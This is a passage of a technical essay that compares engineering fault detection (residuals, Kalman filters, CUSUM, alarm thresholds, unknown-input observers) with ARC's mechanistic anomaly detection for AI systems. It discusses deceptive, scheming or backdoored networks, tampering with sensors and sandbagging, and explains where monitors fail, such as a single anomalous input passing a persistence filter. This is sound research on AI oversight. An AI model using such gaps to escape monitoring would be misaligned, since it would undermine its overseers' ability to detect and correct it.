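|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted: 10.1, 0, 0.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Tampering: 0, 0, 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bad output by the usual route: 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Bad output by a new route: 10, 5, 0 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 0 | −25 |

The last two rows show why the test applies only when the actual loss is low. A bad output that arises in the usual way leaves no residual, and one that arises in a new way can make the residual negative. In both cases the high loss is enough to reveal the problem without an explanation. The residual is meant to catch bad outputs that have low loss. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of a financial assistant that buys stocks and moves money between accounts. Its loss is low on trusted data because it makes good decisions,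 but on a new input its loss might be low because it has set up a money-laundering scheme that the loss function does not detect.

In *Heuristic Arguments*, a short talk on ARC's plan, Neyman argues that estimating the loss on x* is useful even though the monitor could run the network and calculate it. The estimate shows whether the features of the network that explain its good performance on trusted data are enough to predict good performance on x*. If they are, the network is not behaving anomalously; otherwise, something else is producing the good result.

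So the estimator must be unable, or at least not allowed, to compute the answer on its own. Christiano and colleagues require this of an estimator, which should take account of the arguments it receives and not produce new ones. If Y is written as the constant 2, the estimate has to be 2, but if Y is written as 2·2, the estimate does not have to be 4 until an argument carries out the multiplication. An estimator that did all the arithmetic in M on its own would be another perfect copy of the network, with a residual of zero on every input.

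A plant model gives a prediction for each moment, while Π explains an average over many inputs. This difference does not matter for the first requirement on a residual, that it stay near zero in normal operation. Under the rules for sums and proofs given earlier, the estimated average loss over a finite trusted set is the average of the estimates for its members. Those rules also ensure that no estimate is negative if Π includes a proof that the loss is never negative. Suppose the estimated average over 1,000 trusted inputs is 0.01. The individual estimates then add up to 10, so at most 10 inputs can have an estimated loss of 1 or more. Since the actual loss is also never negative, at most 10 inputs can have a residual of 1 or more.

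For a new input there is no such guarantee in either direction, and much depends on the kind of argument Π contains. "The output equals a" applies to single inputs. If Π instead contained only the facts that the trusted outputs average 10 and have a variance of 0.01, that would be enough to estimate the average loss correctly. But these facts give no reason to expect anything different for the tampering input, so an estimator that carried the average over would predict a loss of 0.01 and raise no alarm. Neyman's version deals with this by requiring the explanation to involve features of the network's activations, which the monitor can then evaluate on x*.

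Neyman contrasts this with ordinary outlier detection, which checks whether the activations on x* look unlike those on trusted data. One problem he sees is that a simple detector treats all directions of change as equally important. If the toy network also received a fourth number that had no effect on the output, an unusual value of it would set off such a detector. The explanation residual would not change, because the estimated loss would stay the same. Some other harmless changes do raise the residual. An input with a = 0 and b = 10 has a residual of 100 whether b stands for tampering or for a legitimate new way to reach the same result.

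The other problem is that an anomaly may not show up as a linear function of the activations. Neyman's example of a simple feature is the product of three activations. Suppose each of three activations is 1 or −1 equally often on trusted inputs, any two of them are independent, and the product of all three is always 1. On a new input the product is −1. Each activation, and each pair of activations, still takes values that occur on trusted inputs, so a detector based on averages and covariances doesn't score the new input as more anomalous. If the network's good performance depends on the product, an explanation that includes it would fail on the new input. But somebody has to find that feature first, and even a small network has many possible products of three activations.

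### How much the normal reasons account for

ARC's first proposal, in 2022, starts from a number f(x) calculated from the network's output, such as whether the network predicts that the diamond will appear safe. It has no loss function. On the trusted set, f varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the trusted set, and how much comes from new reasons.

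For the toy network, let f be the output, which has a mean of 10. If a rises to 10.3, the deviation is 0.3 and the normal reason accounts for all of it. If instead a stays at 10 and t rises to 11, the output is 110, the deviation is 100, and the normal reason accounts for none of it. This resembles a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger that someone has trained into a network. ARC proposed backdoors as a test problem, in which a network behaves normally on clean data and gives very large outputs on the attacker's inputs.

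The tampering input is harder to handle because with a = 0, b = 0 and t = 2, the output is 10 and the deviation is 0, so there seems to be nothing to explain. The monitor has to examine the contributions to the deviation separately. The normal reason contributes a − 10 = −10, and the ReLU term contributes +10. Subtracting the normal contribution from the total gives 0 − (−10) = 10, which is the difference between the actual output and the output predicted from a. The loss-based test in effect squares the same kind of difference, giving 100.

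Dividing a deviation among reasons is easy when the output is a sum but harder when the reasons interact. If f is the product of two activations that are each normally 1, and both rise to 3, the deviation is 9 − 1 = 8. Raising either activation alone would have produced a deviation of 2. The remaining 4 arises only because both rose together, and there is no single correct way to divide it. ARC described its aim as a nonlinear form of attribution while it was working on backdoor detection in the special case where covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance of the network's output on the training set. Its fuller proposal is to compare many partial explanations of the trusted behaviour and use the one that accounts for the least on the new input.

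The attribution form shows more clearly than the loss form what ARC hoped to find in a deceptive network. In training, such a network's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After release, its answers also vary with its strategy. Honest and dishonest behaviour may use the same parts of the network, so a monitor that only checked which parts were active could miss the change. ARC hoped that a monitor could still distinguish variation caused by beliefs from variation caused by strategy. The loss-based test would require a low actual loss, which false answers have only if the loss function fails to detect that they are false.

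### A trusted model as the second sensor

In the tests so far, it is hard to say exactly what counts as an anomaly, because that depends on which reasons count as "different". Safe distillation is a version of the problem with a clear definition. It involves two networks that do the same task, one slow and one fast. People trust only the slow one to behave well on unfamiliar inputs, but it takes too long to use every time. An anomaly is an input on which the fast network behaves differently from how the slow one would.

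Running both networks and comparing their answers would be hardware redundancy, with the slow network as the second sensor. A second sensor adds expense, and running the slow network on every input would remove the reason for having the fast one. Safe distillation replaces the slow network with a calculation, as an engine computer estimates air flow from engine speed and manifold pressure.

Christiano and colleagues begin with a set of arguments Π that makes the following estimate low over the trusted distribution:

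G(E[‖fast(x) − slow(x)‖²] | Π)

The expression inside the expectation is the squared distance between the two outputs, so Π explains why the networks agree. For a new input x*, the monitor runs only the fast network and records everything it computes, which is called its computational trace. It then calculates

G(slow(x*) | Π, trace of the fast network on x*)

as an estimate of what the slow network would have answered. The corresponding residual is the fast network's output minus this estimate. If the reason for their agreement still holds on x*, the residual should be small.

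The toy network can serve as the fast network. The slow network computes a by a lengthy, reliable method and returns it. The two agree on trusted data because b and the ReLU term are zero there. In the trace for the tampering input, a is 0 and the ReLU term adds 10. The monitor estimates that the slow network would output 0, using the argument that the slow network's output equals the fast network's first term. The fast network outputs 10, so the monitor finds a residual of 10 without running the slow network.

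The example works because the fast network contains the quantity that the slow network calculates. In the post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi doubts that real networks will match in this way. He describes a case in which the slow system reasons at length in words and the fast one might be a schemer, a network that gives good answers in training only until it can tell that training is over. ARC's rough idea, as he understood it, was to look for parts of the two systems that play equivalent roles. He challenges this step with his example of the chess network and the exhaustive search, since the network has no internal counterpart to most of the positions in the search. In the engine, air flow, speed and pressure belong to one physical process and an equation connects them, whereas the chess network and the search have no matching parts and agree because both find good moves.

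Matolcsi thinks less extreme cases are similarly hopeless. A fast network that produces its answer in a single pass has no obvious equivalent of a long written chain of reasoning. He expects a trusted slow system to make anomalies easier to define but not much easier to detect, and he thinks researchers will still have to solve the general problem of recognising anomalies from a set of examples. He says most of ARC's theoretical work while he was there assumed a slow, reliable system.

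He also gives the best reason to think the task is possible in principle. The monitor only needs to be as capable as the fast network, which has been solving the same problems as the slow one. The right parts of the fast network might therefore be enough to predict the slow one's answer. In chess, a network that loses on purpose might first work out the best move and then play another. A monitor that could find the best move in the activations would detect that the network played a different one, without doing any search. This would fail if the network could play badly without first finding the best move.

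Another answer to Matolcsi's objection is that the formula does not require matching parts. Any argument that lowers the estimated difference between the two outputs will do, and an argument about why a certain kind of evaluation tends to find good moves might qualify. A record of past agreement between the two systems is not enough, because ARC wants to explain the network from its weights. Nobody has given a qualifying argument for chess. The objection therefore does not rule out safe distillation, but it does rule out the most obvious way to do it.

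The same approach could apply to a slow checker for catastrophic outputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest estimating the checker's verdict on x* from Π and the network's trace, and running the checker only when necessary. Matolcsi points out that safe distillation is a special case of this. If only one answer is safe, the checker can compute that answer and compare it with the network's.

### Errors that cannot be predicted

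A Kalman filter's residuals have a property that the parity relation's lack. If the plant model is correct and the noise is independent from one step to the next, each residual is uncorrelated with every earlier one:

E[r(k)r(j)] = 0 whenever j ≠ k

In the noisy tank, successive residuals from the parity relation have a correlation of −0.31 because of sensor error. If the sensor reads too high at one step, the residual is too high. The next prediction starts from that inflated reading, so the next residual tends to be too low. After a residual of +3 litres, the next one averages about −0.9 litres. An engineer who notices this pattern can correct for it. The Kalman filter already includes every such correction, leaving only error that past measurements don't help predict.

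The counterpart for a heuristic estimator is the requirement that it cannot predict its own errors, with arguments in place of measurements. Christiano and colleagues give two formal versions. The first, which they call iterated estimation, is the condition from the previous section: for every expression Y, and for all sets of arguments Π and Π′ with Π′ ⊆ Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

The other version, error orthogonality, says that for all expressions X and Y, and for all sets of arguments Π, Π₁ and Π₂ with Π₁ ⊆ Π and Π₂ ⊆ Π,

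G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is an estimate of another quantity, X, made from arguments that the estimator had already used for Y. Under the condition, the second factor should not help predict the first. If it did, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y, just as a correction based on the last residual improves the parity relation.

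The sum of decimal digits from the previous section shows why the arguments in Π₁ and Π₂ must belong to Π. Let Y be the sum of the twenty digits and X the digit for √101. Suppose Π and Π₁ are empty, so that the estimates of Y and X are 90 and 4.5, but Π₂ contains the proof that X is 5. That proof raises the best estimate of Y to 90.5, so the expected error is 0.5 and the whole expression equals 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. Nothing is wrong with the original estimate, since its error is predictable only with a proof that it did not use.

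Error orthogonality closely matches the Kalman filter's property of uncorrelated residuals. Let Y be the next measurement, Π the measurements so far, and X an earlier residual. If ordinary expected values replace G, the condition requires the next residual to be uncorrelated with the earlier one. Christiano and colleagues take the condition from a law of probability theory that also makes the Kalman filter's residuals uncorrelated when the noise is normally distributed.

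The condition still allows an explanation to leave things out, as an explanation must. In the toy network, the error of "y equals a" on the tampering input is easy to predict from t. But t does not appear in the explanation, and the estimator has to remove only the errors that are predictable from its own arguments. Similarly, a Kalman filter's residuals are uncorrelated with the measurements it has received, but they can be strongly correlated with a sensor not connected to it. In both cases, whatever the prediction leaves out can remain in the residual, where a monitor may detect it.

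The main difference is what the averages are taken over. The noise in a plant is different at every step, so an engineer can check the Kalman filter's property against a record. In 1,000 residuals from a healthy tank, the measured correlation between neighbours should usually be within about 0.06 of zero, and a value of −0.31 would stand out. But a mathematical expression has only one value. The sixth decimal digit of √101, for example, is always 5. Error orthogonality instead averages over the estimator's own uncertainty, which is the outer G in the formula, so the test relies on the same estimator it is testing.

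Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to two difficulties. First, an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation just by recognising any expression of the form G(Y | Π), calculating G(Y | Π′) and returning that, without being sensible in any other respect. Second, even the simplest equation that follows from either condition contains the estimator's own code, so the conditions are of little help to someone still trying to write that code.

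Their alternative, averaging errors over a known distribution of expressions, avoids both difficulties. An estimate f(Y) is then accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0

This can be checked the same way as a Kalman filter. For instance, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the estimate be 3c₂. The error is 2c₁, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with the estimate. But its average product with c₁ is 2, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate would correct it.

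The correction is easy here because the correlations are known. The intractable case mentioned earlier was the average product of many jointly normal variables. Christiano and colleagues prove that exactly calculating the correlation needed to combine two simple estimates of that average is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. They also object that the choice of distribution is arbitrary, whereas a Kalman filter's distribution describes the noise in an actual plant. They conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality, and that they have no satisfactory formal version of the principle of unpredictable errors.

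## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor turns a residual into a decision by comparing some measure of its size with a threshold. Sheikhi and colleagues write the rule as

J(r) > J_th: alarm

J(r) ≤ J_th: no alarm

where J is the chosen measure, such as the residual's absolute value, and J_th is the threshold. With a perfect linear model of a plant without noise, the threshold could be zero. In practice, a low threshold leads to false alarms and a high one to missed faults.

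### A threshold from the noise

An engineer who knows how the noise is distributed can set the threshold from the false-alarm rate the operators will accept. In the healthy tank, the Kalman filter's residual has a standard deviation of 1.56 litres. If the noise is normally distributed, the residual goes beyond three standard deviations, or 4.7 litres, 0.27% of the time. The monitor computes a residual every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day, so a threshold of 4.7 litres causes about 23 false alarms a day. A threshold of four standard deviations, or 6.2 litres, causes about one every two days, but it slows detection. Once the residual has settled after a leak of 0.3 litres per second, nearly half of the readings cross the lower threshold and only 15% cross the higher one, so the monitor needs about two readings to detect the leak with the lower threshold and six or seven with the higher.

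These figures depend on the noise being normally distributed. Gustafsson supports this assumption in *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection* with measurements from a small motion sensor, whose errors follow the normal curve closely and are independent from one moment to the next.

Most machines have several residuals, with noise of different sizes and often correlated. Gustafsson rescales and combines them so that in a healthy plant each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The sum of their squares then has a chi-squared distribution, which gives the threshold for any false-alarm rate. With two residuals the formula is short. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the point (r₁, r₂) is further than h from zero, then

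P(false alarm) = e^(−h²/2)

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold h is 3.72. Even slight measurement noise can affect diagnosis. In Gustafsson's simulation of an electric motor, diagnosis from one pair of residuals separated two faults perfectly without noise, but became more or less random at a signal-to-noise ratio of 221.

### Evidence over time

A leak of 0.1 litres per second moves the tank's average residual by only 1.5 litres, or about one standard deviation. JMP's *Cumulative Sum Control Charts*, a manual page for statistics software, describes tests on single readings as ineffective for shifts this small, although they catch sudden shifts of two or three standard deviations. A small shift that lasts is easier to detect by adding up the evidence. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does this with a running total:

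g(k) = max(g(k−1) + s(k) − ν, 0)

The monitor raises an alarm when g passes a threshold, then resets g to zero. In Gustafsson's version, s(k) is the squared size of the residual minus its healthy average, divided by its healthy variance. The drift ν is a fixed amount subtracted at every step so that ordinary noise does not build up. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long quiet period from pushing g so low that a later alarm is delayed.

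A leak always pushes the tank's residual down, so s(k) can be the residual with its sign reversed, measured in standard deviations. Let ν be 0.5 and the threshold 5. In a healthy tank, s averages zero, the drift pulls g back towards zero, and a false alarm occurs about once in 930 steps. The small leak raises the average of s to 1, so g grows by about 0.5 per step and reaches the threshold after about ten steps, or less than two minutes. A test on single readings with the same false-alarm rate would take nearly nine minutes on average to detect the leak.

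Gustafsson describes a similar trade-off for tests that use a sliding window of recent measurements. The number of wrong decisions falls quickly as the window gets longer, but a longer window takes more time to fill with data from after the fault.

A persistence filter is a cruder method that raises an alarm only when most of the recent readings have crossed the threshold. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues used one in the winning entry in a 2025 competition to diagnose faults in a car engine's air path, described in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*. They trained a neural network to reproduce the engine's signals from two healthy drives and used its errors as residuals. They first set each signal's threshold at its largest error on the healthy drives, then adjusted the thresholds to balance detections against false alarms. Their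 filter declares a fault when at least 80% of the last 140 samples, or seven seconds of driving at 20 samples a second, are over a threshold. It then leaves the alarm on for the rest of the drive, on the stated assumption that faults do not come and go.

On the data supplied for the competition, the alarm was on for an average of 87% of the time a fault was present, with no false alarms. The filter delayed some detections. With a 4-millimetre leak in the intake manifold, the alarm was on only for the last 14% of the faulty driving. Coursey and colleagues suggest that a more sensitive filter, such as half of the last three seconds, might have detected this leak earlier, but with more false alarms.

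### A residual without noise

A network with fixed weights and no randomness always gives the same output for the same input, and therefore the same explanation residual. An engineer can halve the noise in a sensor by averaging four independent readings, but averaging repeated runs of the network on the same input doesn't change the residual. If the network samples its words at random, the monitor can record the random numbers and treat them as part of the input. The residual still varies between trusted inputs, and all of this variation comes from what the explanation leaves out.

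For example, take the toy network y = a + b + 10·ReLU(t − 1) and the explanation "y equals a". Suppose b varies around 0 on trusted inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The residual, which is the difference between the actual and the predicted output, is then b, and a threshold of 0.3 might be sensible. Adding b to the explanation would remove this variation and allow a threshold of zero. But it would also remove the residual from the tampering input with a = 0 and b = 10. Sheikhi and colleagues describe the same conflict in plants, where making a residual less sensitive to model errors often makes it less sensitive to faults.

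Sensor noise often follows a normal curve because it is the sum of many small independent effects, but what an explanation leaves out could have any distribution. Suppose b is 5 on one trusted input in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.16, and a normal curve with that standard deviation would almost never produce a value of 5. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to count how often trusted inputs cross it.

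Gathering evidence over time is also less useful for neural networks than for plants. A leak continues until somebody repairs it, but a plan to steal the diamond may be a single input among thousands of ordinary ones. The engine filter requires 112 of 140 samples to exceed the threshold, so it would miss a single anomalous sample, however large the residual. A cumulative sum would respond to a single very large residual but not to a moderate one. The monitor therefore has to assess each input separately. If a deceptive network began giving false answers after its release, it might produce a run of anomalies that a cumulative sum could detect, but the first false answer might already have done the damage.

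### ARC's test over partial explanations

ARC proposed a test that judges one input at a time. It uses the sub-explanations described earlier, or partial explanations, which keep only some of an explanation's mechanisms, because the trusted set may contain a few unnoticed cases of tampering. The test has four steps:

1. Find an explanation of why the diamond usually appears safe on the trusted set.
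2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the probability of all bad reasons together in that set.
3. Call a partial explanation "plausibly good" if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set.
4. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, work out how much of this each plausibly good explanation accounts for, and take the smallest amount.

If the smallest amount is zero, the monitor assumes that the diamond appears safe for an abnormal reason.

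In the simplest case, each appearance of the diamond has exactly one reason, and reason k has probability p_k. A set S of reasons is plausibly good if

Σ p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ p_k over all reasons

Suppose the diamond appears safe on every trusted input. It is there under the main lights in 60% of cases, under the night lights in 39%, and under the emergency lights in 0.95%. In the remaining 0.05%, somebody tampered with the cameras and nobody noticed. The result depends on ε:

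| ε | What a plausibly good set can leave out | What the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Nothing | Nothing, so it misses tampering |
| 0.1% | Tampering | Tampering |
| 1% | Tampering, the emergency lights, or both | Tampering, and every case under the emergency lights |

The test works without identifying the bad reasons. If ε is large enough, the set of all good reasons is plausibly good, so the smallest amount explained can never exceed what the good reasons explain. When the diamond appears only because of tampering, the good reasons explain nothing, and the monitor flags the input. But the monitor also raises a false alarm on any input whose reason is rare enough to leave out. ε acts like a threshold, except that raising it catches more anomalies and causes more false alarms. When several reasons contribute to the same picture, the smallest amount explained can also fall between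 none and all of it, so the operators need a second threshold to decide how small an amount should trigger the alarm.

ARC gives an extreme example of the false alarms. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and the diamond normally appears safe for a billion different, equally important reasons, which ARC imagines as types of object permanence. On any ordinary input, the diamond appears safe because of one of these types. A plausibly good explanation can leave out any one type, so the test cannot distinguish that type from tampering, and the monitor would flag every ordinary input.

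ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, and suggests two remedies. One is to make ε smaller. If ε were one in ten billion, no plausibly good explanation could leave out a whole type, but the trusted set would have to be correspondingly free of tampering. The other is to have the AI produce a range of plans in which the reasons for the diamond's safety occur in roughly their normal proportions. If a batch of 1,000 plans relied on 1,000 different types, a plausibly good explanation could leave out only one type and would still account for 999 plans. If half the plans relied on tampering, an explanation that left out tampering would account for only 500. But if only one plan relied on tampering, that explanation would also account for 999, so this remedy has the same weakness as a persistence filter.

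The test also depends on ARC's rule that partial explanations may leave out mechanisms but not individual inputs. Without this rule, for any new input, some partial explanation could leave it out and still cover nearly all of the trusted set. The smallest amount would then be zero for every input, and the test would be useless.

Engineers have a milder form of this problem when they monitor many residuals. If 1,000 independent residuals each have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise a false alarm 63% of the time. Partial explanations overlap, so they are not independent, but allowing more of them can only lower the smallest amount and so increase false alarms.

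### How many alarms are real

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if real anomalies are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through an example from computer security. A small installation logs a million records a day and has two attempted break-ins a day, each affecting about ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms a day, so even if the detector catches both break-ins, only about 2% of its alarms are real. With a rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds are real. If the detector then catches only 70% of break-ins, the share falls only to 58%, so the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve such a low rate and still catch at least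 half of the break-ins, and expected security staff to learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong.

Suppose a network receives a million inputs a day, ten of which are real anomalies, and its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten anomalies, the share of real alarms is

10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, the full working time of about ten people. The false-alarm rate would have to be one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

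False alarms are less of a problem if each alarm triggers an automatic check. In safe distillation, the monitor could respond to each alarm by running the slow, trusted network. Suppose 1,010 inputs out of a million raise an alarm, and 99% of those alarms are false. If the slow network needs 100 times as much computation as the fast one, running it on all 1,010 adds only about 10% to the fast network's computation.

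The operators also have to show that the false-alarm rate is as low as they think. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no alarms on 3,000 independent trusted inputs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So 3,000 trusted inputs without an alarm show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. If no harmful event occurs among n patients, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless. To show a false-alarm rate of at most one in 100,000, the operators would need 300,000 trusted inputs without an alarm. If one of the 3,000 inputs raised an alarm, they would need about 4,700 in total, with no other alarms, to show a rate of at most 0.1%.

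The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. To show a rate of at most 0.1% in each of ten languages, the operators would need 3,000 inputs per language.

The inputs in such a test must be ones that nobody used to find the explanation or set the threshold, and they must resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. For example, the engine monitor raised no false alarms in 23 drives, but each included only about two minutes of healthy driving before the fault began, and Coursey and colleagues had used 16 of them to tune the system. When the judges tested it on healthy city driving, a pattern new to the system, the false-alarm rate was 91.3%.

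ε needs similar evidence. To show by counting alone that tampering affects at most 0.1% of the trusted set, people would have to examine 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no tampering. In the example with a billion reasons, ε has to be below one in a billion, so they would have to examine more than three billion.

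## Untrusted inputs in the place of faults

Of the pairs in this comparison, faults and untrusted inputs match least well. A leak, a stuck valve or a meter that has begun to read low changes the tank, whether or not anybody notices. An untrusted input doesn't change the network, since the weights stay the same. It is untrusted only because nobody has checked it, and most unchecked inputs are harmless.

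### Faults and disturbances in the equations

To represent faults and disturbances, engineers add two terms to the plant model:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Ed(k) + Ff(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

Here d(k) is the size of the disturbance at step k, and f(k) is the size of the fault. The matrices E and F set where each enters the plant and in what proportions. For a single open tank, 5 litres of rain in a step means d = 5 with E = 1, and a leak of 3 litres means f = 3 with F = −1. Both are additive, meaning the amount they add or remove does not depend on the state or the command.

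A multiplicative fault changes a coefficient. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) represents a weakened actuator by multiplying its command by a factor g, which is 1 for a healthy actuator and at least 0 but less than 1 for a faulty one. Suppose the pump that fills the tank has g = 0.8. At a command of 2.0 litres per second, the tank receives 16 litres in a 10-second step instead of the 20 the model predicts, a shortfall of 4 litres. At 0.5 litres per second, the shortfall is 1 litre. When the pump is off, there is no shortfall, so no residual can reveal the fault.

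Engineers often treat a multiplicative fault as an additive one whose size varies. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that this can make the fault's size impossible to estimate. In their example, one fault multiplies three signals. Treating it as additive turns one unknown into three, and a plant with only two outputs does not provide enough information to estimate them.

In the toy network y = a + b + 10·ReLU(t − 1), the explanation is "y equals a". Collecting everything else in one term gives

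y = a + f, with f = b + 10·ReLU(t − 1)

On trusted inputs f is zero. When an input acts through a route that the trusted data never used, f is nonzero and changes the output by that amount, as a sensor fault adds an error to a reading. Such an input is therefore most like an additive fault. A multiplicative fault would correspond to an altered weight, such as a coefficient of 0.8 in front of a, and no input can alter a weight.

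An input can have a similar effect, though, if the network uses one part of the input to switch the effect of another part on or off. Filan's example of a system that behaves well until day 50 works like this. A simple version is y = g·a, where the network sets g to 1 before day 50 and to 0 from then on. The change in g has the same effect as an actuator that stops working. It does not affect y when a is 0, just as the weak pump's fault can't be seen when the pump is off.

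In every case, b and t arrive as part of the network's input, whereas a leak is not among the plant model's inputs. They are more like commands that affect the plant but are missing from the model. Suppose the tank has a second inlet valve that stayed shut while the engineer recorded data from the healthy plant. The first time an operator opens it, the level rises faster than the model predicts and the alarm goes off, although nothing has broken. The engineer would add the valve to B. Adding b to the explanation of the toy network would also stop the alarm, but it would do so for every use of b, including harmful ones.

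Some faults in control engineering also leave the hardware untouched. Sheikhi and colleagues count deliberate manipulation among the causes of faults, and discuss attacks on the control loops that balance supply and demand in power networks. The attacker's signals imitate natural fluctuations and arrive through the same channels, so a monitor has to tell the two apart. This case is closer to the vault than a leak is, but the engineer still starts from a model of how the network responds to natural fluctuations, and can test a monitor against both fluctuations and attacks.

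### New routes that do no harm

Suppose that in the toy network, a measures how strongly the network predicts an undisturbed diamond, b does the same for a diamond that some new defence has saved, and the last term represents tampering with the cameras. An output of 10 means a normal picture. When a = 0, b = 10 and t = 0, the new defence has saved the diamond and the output is 10. The explanation predicts 0, so the residual is 10, or 100 in the version that uses the loss. The tampering input described earlier produces the same numbers, so any threshold that catches the tampering also catches the defence.

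Xu's rule for the day-50 system leads to the same problem. He wants the monitor to flag anything that was constant in training and later changes. But as he told Filan, a network trained on data from before 2024 hasn't been trained on 2024 dates either. A monitor that follows the rule would therefore flag New Year's Day 2024 as well as day 50.

Xu thinks false alarms are manageable as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. The operators could list every mechanism that appears on the trusted set, flag any others, and add a flagged mechanism to the list once they had found it harmless. With a million trusted inputs, Xu expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million, because a more common mechanism would already have appeared. This is right for a single mechanism, but the total rate can be much higher if there are many rare ones. If 10,000 harmless mechanisms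 each occur once in a million inputs, about 37% of them will be missing from the trusted set, and at first about one new input in 270 will raise a false alarm.

Outside the trusted distribution there is no such limit. Christiano gives the standard example in ARC's original proposal. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or because somebody tampers with the sensors. Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted robberies. Christiano believes the monitor could distinguish tampering from the clever defence. But it might also distinguish the clever defence from an ordinary day with no attempt, and then it would flag an inventive solution as readily as tampering. He considers this a more severe problem than the false alarms caused by the choice of ε.

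Matolcsi gives a more extreme case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A robber builds a swarm of nanobots that grab the diamond. The AI guarding the diamond builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. No case in the trusted set involves nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this battle and still exclude tampering with a camera.

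According to Matolcsi, the rest of ARC agreed that a case like this would probably raise a false alarm, but disagreed with him about how common such cases would be. He expected constant false alarms, even when a robber used a slightly different drilling machine from usual, while others thought only stranger events would cause them. He also doubted that the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm whose alarms they could count.

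Whether a new input sets off the alarm would depend partly on how general the explanation was. Suppose the trusted set includes 1,000 robberies with 1,000 different drills, all of which fail against the vault wall. The rule "the wall is too hard to drill through" is much shorter than a list of what happened to each drill, and it also covers new drills. If every robber had used the same drill, an explanation that mentioned only that drill could be just as short, and a different drill might set off the alarm. So varied trusted data should reduce false alarms about drills, but they would do little to prevent them for nanobots if all the robbers in the data used drills.

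### Removing a known disturbance

Control engineers use unknown-input observers as a standard way to stop harmless disturbances from raising alarms. Such an observer estimates the plant's state correctly however large the disturbance is. The earlier example of two identical tanks in the rain shows how it works.

The observer calculates the disturbance from the part of the measurements that the rest of the model does not explain. If there is no fault or noise, then

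d(k) = H[y(k+1) − C(Ax(k) + Bu(k))], where H = ((CE)ᵀCE)⁻¹(CE)ᵀ

For the two tanks, the level sensors measure the volumes directly and the rain adds the same amount to each, so E is a column of two ones and H averages the two unexplained gains. Suppose the engineer knows both volumes at the start of a step. During the step, 5 litres of rain fall into each tank and the first tank leaks 3 litres. The unexplained gains are 2 and 5 litres, so the estimate of the rain is their average, 3.5 litres. Subtracting it leaves the monitor with residuals of −1.5 and +1.5 litres. In a storm that adds 50 litres to each tank, with the same leak, the gains are 47 and 50, the estimate is 48.5, and the residuals are still −1.5 and +1.5.

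The design does not require knowing how much rain falls or when. Nazari (2015), in *A Review of the Unknown Input Observer with Examples*, designs an observer for a car's suspension in which one unknown disturbance acts equally on all four state variables. In the simulation, the error in the estimated state disappears within about 1.5 seconds. But the design does require E, the direction in which the disturbance pushes the plant. It also requires sensors that respond to the disturbance, a condition engineers write as rank(CE) = rank(E). *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) points out that no such observer exists when there are more unknown inputs than measurements.

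Removing a disturbance can also remove a fault. Witczak, Korbicz and Józefowicz (2013) prove in *Design of unknown input observers for non-linear stochastic systems* that a fault stays visible in the residual if and only if the combined matrix [CE CF] has full rank. This means that no combination of faults may affect the sensors in the same way as some combination of disturbances. A leak in the first tank meets this condition because it affects only one sensor, but equal leaks in both tanks do not.

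Witczak and colleagues also criticise the usual assumption that the engineer knows E, which they say is true only in relatively simple cases. They instead estimate E from recordings of the plant without faults, searching for the E that minimises the average squared residual among those that leave faults visible. Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, devotes a chapter to approximating E and applies the results to faults in a jet engine's sensors.

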